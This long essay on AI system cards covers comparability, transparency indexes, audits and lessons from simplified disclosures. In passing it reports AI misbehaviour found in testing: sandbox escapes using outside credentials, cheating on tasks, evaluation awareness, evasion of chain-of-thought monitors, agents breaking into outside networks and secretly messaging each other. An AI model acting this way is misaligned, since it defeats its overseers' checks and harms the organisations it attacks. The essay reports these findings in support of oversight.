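Adding a third developer makes the comparison harder. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents for five leading models released in 2025. Anthropic's covered cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), and OpenAI's covered cybersecurity stress tests. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 focused on refusal of harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, and dual-use risk. A reader might learn how well Claude attacks a network and how often Grok refuses harmful requests, but could not compare the two models on either measure.

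### How settings change a score

Campsie and colleagues met the same difficulty when they condensed system cards into trading cards. Developers often ran different tests, and when they used the same benchmark, the version, tools, subset of tasks or reasoning effort (how long the model may think) might differ. Two long cards can therefore have very few results in common. Campsie and colleagues do not blame the developers for inventing tests, since the old ones may no longer capture the risks that matter.

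A test's time limit can greatly change its result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network 12 times. The model succeeded every time, but the median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who stopped each run after ten hours would have recorded a success rate of 50% at most. Both percentages would be accurate, but a reader who saw them without the time limits could think they described different models.

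Safeguards change scores too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, which interfered even though the tasks didn't involve cyberattacks. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a score for Fable may partly measure Opus's performance.

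Even finding the same topic in two documents can be difficult. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 different names, and evaluation information under 52. Most of these documents were much shorter than a frontier developer's system card, so the count is better evidence about AI documentation in general than about the longest cards.

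One outsider could solve much of the problem by running the same tests on every model. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate of cheating on tasks to get a better score was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

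These differences are too large to ignore, although the test has only 25 scenarios and a different set might produce a different ranking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the tracker. That calls for some caution, but Nvidia's models did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

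### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known attempt to compare developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers first published in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company might disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

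The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices. Seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that those two companies disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

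The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop may partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies, two of which got the lowest scores. Better evidence that companies became less transparent comes from those that withdrew information they had once published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

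The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are the safest. Companies ran many tests but often said little about their methods, and outsiders usually lacked the detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader of a system card cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

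Transparency scores are hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI around 80%, one of the highest scores of any developer, while Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last in their Transparency Index. Mamirov and colleagues used AI models to judge whether public documents covered each topic, and gave nearly half of their marks to safety tests and critical risks. The Transparency Index has many more questions about training data, energy and the effects of a model after release. The two teams may also have assessed different versions of xAI's model, Grok.

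### Why accounts are easier to compare

The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) compares current AI disclosures to American accounting in the 1920s, when companies followed different rules. Work towards common accounting standards began only after the stock market crash of 1929. The project recommends starting with a small set of required facts and adding to it over time, because complicated systems that work have usually developed from simple ones.

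The comparison with accounting is helpful, but standardizing AI tests is harder. Accountants could spend decades refining how companies report revenue because revenue remained worth measuring, whereas AI benchmarks can become useless within a year. Campsie and colleagues point out that scores on several familiar tests now cluster near the maximum, and that replacing those tests interrupts the record of scores over time. If a standard required every developer to run a particular cyber test in 2026, that test might measure very little by 2028.

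Developers could reduce the problem by running both the old test and its replacement for one or two releases, so that readers could connect the two sets of scores. Anthropic's sandbox test shows how useful an unbroken series can be.

### When a model suspects a test

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other computers. Anthropic built a deliberately weak one and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. It recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

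| Model | Scenarios in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Readers can compare the models because one company ran the same test on all of them, and the results look like rapid progress. But according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

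Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing suspicion less often. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and a count of its remarks would miss that. Anthropic also monitors models during training, reviews transcripts of internal use and inspects the models' internal workings, but outsiders cannot repeat most of that work.

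OpenAI has the same difficulty. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting bad news plainly, but he expects future Astra models to always recognize tests unless the company changes its approach. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, which compares only two models.

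### What outsiders cannot check

Someone who doubts a result in a system card can rarely repeat the test. Developers keep many test questions private, sometimes for the good reason that published questions can end up in the next model's training data. They also test models without safeguards, while the public can use only the version with safeguards. An early version that a developer tested may no longer exist by the time the card comes out.

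Developers leave out some information deliberately. California's SB 53 lets them redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text. A description of how to get around a safeguard should clearly stay private, but readers can't tell whether a given redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer.

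Readers sometimes cannot check a conclusion even when they have the numbers. In one exercise for the Mythos 5.2 card, expert teams used the model to plan difficult biological research. No plan scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. If a developer does not set that score in advance, it can explain away each small increase, and critics cannot show that the developer has broken its own rule.

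### What METR and the AI Security Institute did

External evaluators can fill some of these gaps because developers give them access that the public does not get. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves, tested Anthropic's models on their ability to speed up AI research. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic assessed this risk as low and reported that METR's findings were consistent with that assessment. METR, AISI and Frontier Design also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

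The later METR evaluation led to a dispute. A few days before Anthropic published the 5.2 card, METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore had no basis for being confident that its model stayed below the relevant threshold.

However, METR's estimate concerned a newer model that Anthropic was using internally. METR had also tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate and Anthropic's conclusion about the released model could therefore both be right. Mowshowitz replies that the internal and released models have fairly similar abilities. Someone who read only the card might not have known that Anthropic's conclusion was open to dispute.

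AISI's tests of OpenAI's models were more independent in one respect, because AISI built the test and published the results itself. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network that, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, had no planted way in. AISI tested the models with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

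AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur also reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI admitted a setup error had started the models further inside the network than intended. This made the test easier, though the models still had no login details. AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from both inside and outside the network.

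The results support two of OpenAI's claims. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. It later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability. An outsider using its own test found a similar difference between the two models, which is better evidence than either card could provide alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. AISI did not publish its Zero Energy results until 1 December, so anyone deciding whether to use the models at launch had to do so without those results.

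Developers also publish some outside evaluators' results in their own cards, where the developers decide how much space those results get. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the contributions from AISI and Apollo Research to the chapters on alignment and monitoring take up no more than about five pages, while OpenAI's own work on monitoring takes up more than 25. A short summary may be fair, but readers need the evaluator's own report to learn what the evaluator would have added.

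### How an audit would differ

Outside checking may soon depend less on invitations. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audit duties for AI developers from 2028. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord cannot be enforced in court.

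Calling these checks "audits" may suggest more certainty than they can yet provide. Financial auditors have detailed standards for what a company's accounts should contain, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market. AI evaluators usually have neither comparable standards nor the power to block a model's release.

| Type of check | Is there a shared standard? | What does the checker see? | Can the checker stop a release? |
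|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Yes, for the accounts | The company's financial records | No, but it can refuse to approve the accounts |
| FDA drug review | Yes, in law and detailed guidance | Trial results, including individual patients' data | Yes |
| Testing by METR or AISI | No | The models and information the developer provides | No |

Even before common standards exist, an auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, on the version it named, and followed its own safety framework. These checks would catch a false statement but would not reveal whether the framework was too weak, just as an accountant can approve the books of a badly run company.

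The independence of whoever checks a system card will also matter. TRUSTe's privacy seals, which websites paid for, were a poor guide to how well a site protected its users. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but auditors work under professional rules and investors can sue them.

### What the cards left out in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. The later incident reports give readers a rare chance to see what the system cards had omitted. If the cards had been complete, the reports should have contained few surprises.

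| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic publishes the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The security tests that later prove to have led to breaches begin around this time |
| June | Anthropic publishes the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organizations |
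| August | Anthropic raises its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" |
| 1 September | Anthropic repeats the new estimate in the Fable 5.1 card |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the GPT-6 Astra card |

According to a July report by the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's three breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The company had set up its evaluations incorrectly. Readers of the 319-page June card had to wait about seven weeks for some of the most important evidence about Mythos 5's behavior.

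This does not prove that Anthropic concealed anything, because it may not have noticed the breaches by June, and some may have happened later. But a card can contain only what its developer has noticed, and extra pages would not have helped in this case. The sandbox result of 39% for Mythos 5 would have been a useful warning if it had been available when Anthropic released the model.

The outcome for OpenAI is more mixed. In the GPT-5.6 card, the company warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. This warning was relevant because the Hugging Face intrusion happened the same month. But OpenAI also said the models could not complete an attack on a hardened target, which a reader might have taken to mean that real companies were safe. That statement may be consistent with the intrusion, since the agents involved may have used other models and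 Hugging Face may have been easier to attack than the test targets.

The next cards were more informative. Anthropic explained in the Fable 5.1 card that it had raised its risk estimate because the incidents made it less certain. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, published on 26 August, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card included tests of unintended communication between agents.

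In each case, people learned of the incident from a separate disclosure, not the card. Securities law handles this problem by requiring listed American companies to file a separate report on certain major events within four business days, rather than wait for the next annual report. California requires AI developers to tell the state about the most serious incidents, but it does not require them to correct the card of the model involved.

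### Why few people checked nutrition labels

Even a clear legal duty to disclose may achieve little if nobody checks what companies publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about laws that require developers to describe their training data. It identifies gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. Suppose a writer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her novel. A California law, AB 2013, requires a general statement about whether the data included copyrighted work, which does not answer her question. She would need a way to search the data for her book, which no current policy requires developers to provide.

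The enforcement gap appears when a law requires the right information but nobody makes sure it is accurate. Nutrition labels, which AI researchers and policymakers often cite as a model for AI disclosure, have this gap. In 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading food labels.

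Injunctions are an incomplete measure of enforcement because the FDA can also send warning letters. Some errors, such as those in vitamin content, may also do little harm. Still, an error rate near 50% is evidence against relying on companies to report accurately. Consumers cannot sue under federal law to correct a label, but competitors sometimes can. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about a pomegranate drink while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

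Enforcement of AB 2013 looks weak too. The law names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that fully describes its data may expose itself to much larger copyright claims, so it could save money by breaking the disclosure law.

The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is accurate. Customers cannot reward better data practices if every good model relies on the same practices. Companies may also respond in ways that legislators did not intend. After an American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it carried less risk for companies than leaving it out. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

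### From training data to system cards

The specification gap is just as serious for system cards. A developer can satisfy a duty to summarize its risk assessment by writing that it considers the risk low. An outsider would need the test results, the pass mark and probably access to the model to judge whether the risk is in fact low. To let outsiders check the developer's judgement, a law would have to require developers to disclose more than a summary, at least to evaluators who can keep secrets.

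Enforcement should be somewhat easier. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a model's answers what data it was trained on, but they can test how it behaves, as Gray Swan and AISI did. SB 53 also gives California's attorney general a clear role and allows much larger penalties than AB 2013. But government agencies have few AI experts, and Shen and colleagues doubt that these agencies could verify even a description of a dataset. Checking 200 pages of experiments would take far more expertise. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture employed many scientists and still found checking food labels too expensive.

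The impact gap may be narrower for system cards than for training data. Most leading developers collect as much text from the internet as they can, so a customer who dislikes the practice has few alternatives. The developers' models differ much more in how they behave. A company that cares about cheating can choose a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% over one with a rate of 62.8%, if somebody has tested both in the same way.

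## Would a shorter card, or software that reads the long one, solve the problem?

A shorter card would save its readers time, but experiments on other disclosures suggest that shortening alone would rarely change their decisions. People did change their choices when they saw a simple comparison at the moment of choosing and a better option was available. Software can read a long card in seconds and compare it with earlier ones, but this mainly helps people who already have a question, and neither software nor a shorter card can supply facts that the developer left out.

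### Simpler privacy notices

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether a better-written notice makes people more careful. They needed a situation where privacy plainly mattered, so they had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behavior. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the design. Respondents believed their answers would help researchers develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, all with the same policy. One version followed all the usual advice on clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type, one followed none of it, and the rest fell in between. A control group saw a blank screen.

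The policy should have alarmed anyone who read it. In the clearest version, the researchers wrote that they would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up. Yet the better versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, and so were the people who had seen a blank screen.

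Shortening the notice did not help either. In *The Failure of Transparency*, Ben-Shahar (2017) told a congressional committee that even a simple warning box, similar to a nutrition label, did not change how much personal information people shared.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with Ben-Shahar's earlier book, so they sensibly circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. The experiment was still limited because respondents who noticed the warning could only withhold answers or quit the survey. They had no rival survey with a more favorable policy to choose instead. People may also have trusted the project because it seemed to have a medical purpose.

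Reading a disclosure closely may not change what people think they have agreed to. In a separate experiment, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media excerpts from real privacy policies. Some read vague wording about Google's automated analysis of emails or Facebook's facial recognition, while others read explicit descriptions. There was evidence that participants read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Whichever version they read, many found the practices highly intrusive and assumed they had agreed to them. People seem to rely on their existing beliefs about what companies can do, and clearer wording does not easily change those beliefs.

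### A four-page prospectus

American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares or bonds, must give buyers a prospectus that can run to hundreds of pages. In 2007 the SEC proposed letting them send a summary of two to four pages instead. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the shorter format on 186 administrative, clerical and technical staff at Harvard.

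Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four share funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. A third received the full prospectuses, a third received only summaries, and a third received summaries and could ask for the full prospectuses, which few did. The researchers later paid each person 0.1% of the value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100.

People who received the summaries took 22.5 minutes to choose, compared with 31.2 minutes for the others. But they chose funds with about the same fees and past returns, and were no more confident in their choices.

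The participants chose poorly. Many of the funds charged a load, a one-off fee for buying or selling. If a fund charges 2% when an investor buys, someone who sells after a year needs it to beat a fund without the fee by about 2%. Someone who sells after a month needs to make up the same 2% in that month, equivalent to beating the other fund by 27% a year. Half the participants had a horizon of one month, so they should have picked the funds with the lowest loads. They paid an average of 3%, two percentage points more than necessary, whichever document they had.

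The summary listed the fees, so length did not stop people from avoiding them. Participants ranked fees only sixth among 11 influences on their decision, well behind past performance. They may not have understood loads, or they may not have cared much, since saving two percentage points would have earned them only about $2. They might have chosen more carefully with more money at stake.

Beshears and colleagues acknowledge a different result from a 2008 study by John Kozup and two co-authors, which found that summary information made people more sensitive to a fund's past performance. Kozup's summary was much briefer and compared each fund with similar ones. But the funds were fictional, and participants only rated their intentions and attitudes, with no money at stake.

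The SEC also requires each full prospectus to begin with the summary. Beshears and colleagues expected a summary placed there to have less effect than a separate one, because it is part of a long document that people often don't read. The opening summary of a system card has the same disadvantage.

### A table that gave patients new facts

The drug facts box produced much larger effects. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, developed the box as a one-page table. It shows what happened in clinical trials to people who took a drug and to people who did not, and it lists the most common side effects.

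They tested the drug facts box in two randomized trials with H. Gilbert Welch, Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. The drug names were invented, but the trial data were real, and one drug clearly worked better. The advertisements came with drug facts boxes for 109 people and with the standard list of risks and side effects for the other 122. Of those with the boxes, 70% recognized that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. In the group with boxes, 68% said they would choose the better drug for bothersome heartburn, also a higher share than in the control group.

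The second trial tested the box for drugs to prevent heart disease and had 219 participants, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. With the box, 72% correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Without it, 9% did so, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These trials tested more than brevity, because the box included figures on how well the drugs worked and the standard material did not. Even a patient reader of the standard material could not have found those figures. Participants also answered by post with the material in front of them, and nobody had to take or pay for a drug.

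The evidence for the box is less settled than it looks from the percentages. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that the box improves understanding and choices. But *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information could include only two small trials of fact boxes. Both trials had favorable results, but the guideline made no clear recommendation.

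### Privacy ratings beside the price

The best evidence that a short disclosure can change a purchase comes from a Carnegie Mellon University study, *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007). It used a shopping search engine called Privacy Finder, which placed a row of four boxes beside each result. More green boxes meant that the website's stated practices better matched the shopper's preferences, so shoppers could compare websites without opening a privacy notice.

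INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the final results. Participants bought a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real websites with their own credit cards. The researchers gave each of them $45 for the purchase and let them keep the change, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money. One group saw no icons, another saw the same green boxes but believed they showed how accessible each website was to disabled people, and a third knew the boxes showed privacy.

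The group with privacy ratings made 47.4% of its battery purchases from the high-privacy site, compared with 5.6% for the group without icons. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and zero. The group that thought the boxes showed accessibility bought fewer batteries from the high-privacy site than the group with privacy ratings, so people were responding to what the icons meant and not merely to green squares. Participants were willing to pay an average of 59 cents more for batteries from a shop with better privacy, or about 4% of a typical $15 price.

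Tsai and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were concerned about privacy, so the general public would probably respond less. The ratings also relied on what each website declared about itself, so an icon could show shoppers which site made the best promises but not whether the site kept them.

In a later laboratory study, Egelman, Tsai and Cranor (2009) found that the timing of privacy information also significantly changed how much extra people would pay. Timing mattered less for shoppers who were willing to look at several websites anyway.

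### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people saw | Was a better option at hand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices | One clearer notice, during a survey | No | Little or no change |
| Fund summaries | A short document on each fund, while choosing | Yes, but people misjudged the fees | Same choices in 28% less time |
| Drug facts boxes | Tables of benefits and side effects for two drugs | Yes, in the heartburn trial | Much better understanding, better hypothetical choices |
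| Privacy ratings | An icon beside each shop and its price | Yes, for slightly more money | More purchases from high-privacy shops |

A better option seems necessary but not sufficient, since the Harvard staff ignored the cheaper funds available to them. To use the summaries, they had to find the loads in several documents and relate them to their own investment horizon. The search engine had done the equivalent work for its shoppers before they saw the results.

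The experiments also measured different things. Improving answers to a question about a table is easier than changing what people buy, so the 70% in the heartburn trial and the 47.4% in the shopping study are not comparable. The four studies differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributed.

### "Model facts" and trading cards

The pattern is a useful test for proposals to replace or supplement long AI documents with short ones. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, makes the case for a brief label on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. A law would require the developer of each base model, the original model on which others build, to publish a few facts:

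- the date at which the model's training data end
- the release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

Some of these would help an ordinary user. Someone who knows that a model's training data end in April will not rely on the model alone for the winner of a basketball final in June. The label would also cost little to produce. Perault argues that broad disclosure rules favor large companies over startups, because a large company can employ thousands of lawyers and a startup may have none. The argument deserves attention, but a16z would benefit if the companies it invests in had less to disclose.

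Perault also makes a constitutional argument. American courts are more willing to let the government require a company to publish commercial information if it is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. An appeals court has blocked two Californian disclosure rules, one on assessing risks to children and the other on social media companies' moderation policies. Perault expects courts to object similarly to rules that make AI developers speculate about future dangers. This argument is more persuasive for judgements, such as a developer's view that a risk is "low", than for factual test results, such as the number of simulated networks its model broke into.

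The proposed label has almost nothing on safety. It omits the safeguards, the dangerous abilities the developer tested for, the results of outside evaluations and the reasons for release. A safe model and a dangerous one could have labels that differ only in their benchmark scores. Those scores might be of little use, because the undisputed benchmarks are often the older, saturated ones. Perault would let developers continue to publish system cards voluntarily, so experts need not lose anything. But if legislators adopted the label instead of stricter rules, developers could stop publishing system cards whenever they became inconvenient.

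Campsie and colleagues had a different aim for their trading cards. They wanted to see whether the most useful findings from hundreds of pages would fit in a space the size of a Pokémon card, so that people could tell a real advance from a new set of numbers measured under different conditions. They recognize that some of the most important properties, such as how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, are the hardest to measure.

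A trading card allows a quick comparison without two hours of reading. Its main weakness is its size. A 100-word card would leave out more than 99% of an average system card, including the tools, time limit and safeguards behind each score, which an expert needs to know.

A short label would be most likely to help if it appeared in the menu where people choose a model. An office worker who sees Gray Swan's cheating rates beside the names of two models needs no training to prefer the model with the lower rate. Perault suggests that developers could link to the facts from the user interface or the terms of service. A link in the terms would probably achieve little, because so few shoppers open a software licence.

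A prominent rating could also lead developers to improve the rated number at the expense of everything else, as some hospitals did when they avoided very sick patients to improve their ratings. Independent testers could make this harder by keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly. Since all of this extrapolates from research on batteries and heartburn drugs, legislators would be wise to try such a label on real users before requiring it.

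### What a machine can do with a long document

Experts may want help as much as the public does. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union. In each region, fewer than 11% said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visit.

Software has an advantage over a short label because it can summarize a card differently for each reader. A city official can ask about data retention, and a biologist can ask about laboratory tasks. Anyone who wants to check an answer can still read the original. Software also reduces the accumulation problem, since it can read five cards almost as easily as one.

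In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had a ChatGPT model summarize transcripts of calls with investors and the section of annual reports in which managers discuss their company's results. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained how share prices reacted better than the originals' tone did. The researchers measured bloat as the proportion of text the model cut. The share prices of companies with more bloated documents tended to reflect information less efficiently.

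This suggests that much of the text in company reports adds little for investors. It does not prove that the extra text made prices adjust more slowly, because a complicated business may cause both the longer report and the slower adjustment. The researchers could also use the market's reaction to judge whether a summary had captured what mattered. System cards have no comparable measure, so a summary could omit the most important finding without anyone noticing.

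Software may be most valuable for comparing versions of a card. *Lazy Prices* found that investors were slow to notice changes in wording, and software could look for such changes in every new system card. It could list the tests a developer dropped, the thresholds it changed and the warnings it softened, and it could detect revisions made after publication. A person would still have to decide whether the developer dropped a test because it was obsolete or because the results would have been embarrassing.

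### Errors in machine summaries

A summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee asked leading language models to summarize scientific texts. Most tended to turn limited findings into broader claims, even when asked to be accurate, so "the drug helped these patients" might become "the drug helps patients". Newer models generally did worse than older ones. Models have changed a good deal since then, so the error rate may have changed too.

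The same mistake would matter in a summary of a system card. A summary that gave the 84% figure from Anthropic's blackmail test but left out the forced choice would repeat the error that some headlines made in 2025. Readers can guard against this by asking for the exact passage and page behind each claim, but checking ten passages uses up some of the time the summary saved.

Software is also better at finding a topic in a document than at judging the evidence presented on it. For example, a search for cybersecurity can find a paragraph on the subject that reports no results. This may partly explain why xAI did much better when Mamirov and colleagues had AI models judge its documents than it did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

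### When a developer's model reads the developer's card

Many people would ask Claude about Anthropic's card or ChatGPT about OpenAI's. The developer then controls both the card and the software that reads it. The answers could be biased even if the developer doesn't intend it, because a model trained to be helpful to customers may also have learned the company's way of describing its products.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found some evidence of a related bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). The language models they tested could often recognize their own text and tended to score it more highly than people did. This bias could affect how a model judges a card if the developer used the same model to draft it. The experiment did not involve system cards, though, and its models are now old.

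The problem is worse when a model reads its own card. If researchers suspect that the model hides its abilities, its summary of their evidence is a poor basis for deciding whether it does.

A reader can give the same card to models from two or three developers and look closely wherever their answers differ. This takes little effort and will catch some errors, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and a rival's model could be biased against the card's developer. Some people who want more outside scrutiny also want developers to lend reviewers their best internal models, because cards are getting more complicated. That would make reviewers faster but more dependent on the companies they review, so they would need at least one tool from another source.

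### When firms write for machines

Companies notice who reads their documents. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang used the SEC's download records to identify companies whose filings had many automated readers. Those companies tended to make their filings easier for software to process, which helps everyone who analyzes them.

Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors' software began using it to measure the tone of reports. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the listed words more than other companies did. They did not similarly avoid words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative, which suggests that they were adjusting to the software and not just writing more positively.

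A modern language model is harder to fool than a word list, because it can recognize bad news in neutral language. But a developer can also test its draft more easily. Before publishing a card, the developer could ask several popular models to summarize it, check which problems appear in the summaries, and rewrite passages until the summaries sound reassuring, while keeping every sentence true. A developer could also use this method honestly, to make sure that summaries include the card's most serious warning.

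### What software cannot supply

Software that reads a card can use only the text that the developer published. In June 2026, no summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have included the breaches that Anthropic disclosed seven weeks later. Software might detect that a card lacks results for a test that the previous card included, but it cannot determine what those results would have been.

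Software can't confirm the published results either. It can find two pages that contradict each other, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from a table, but it can't check from the card whether the developer ran the test as described. Developers could help by giving trusted reviewers the test transcripts and code. Software could then search thousands of transcripts for failures the developer missed or played down, which would be much more useful than condensing 200 pages into two.

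The reader also needs some way to respond. Privacy Finder worked because another shop was one click away. A company choosing a model is in a similar position, and software could show it a comparison of several cards while it decides. An employee who must use the model their company bought can learn about a fault in seconds and still have no alternative. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been that model's customer, so even a perfect summary of its card would have given them no decision to make.
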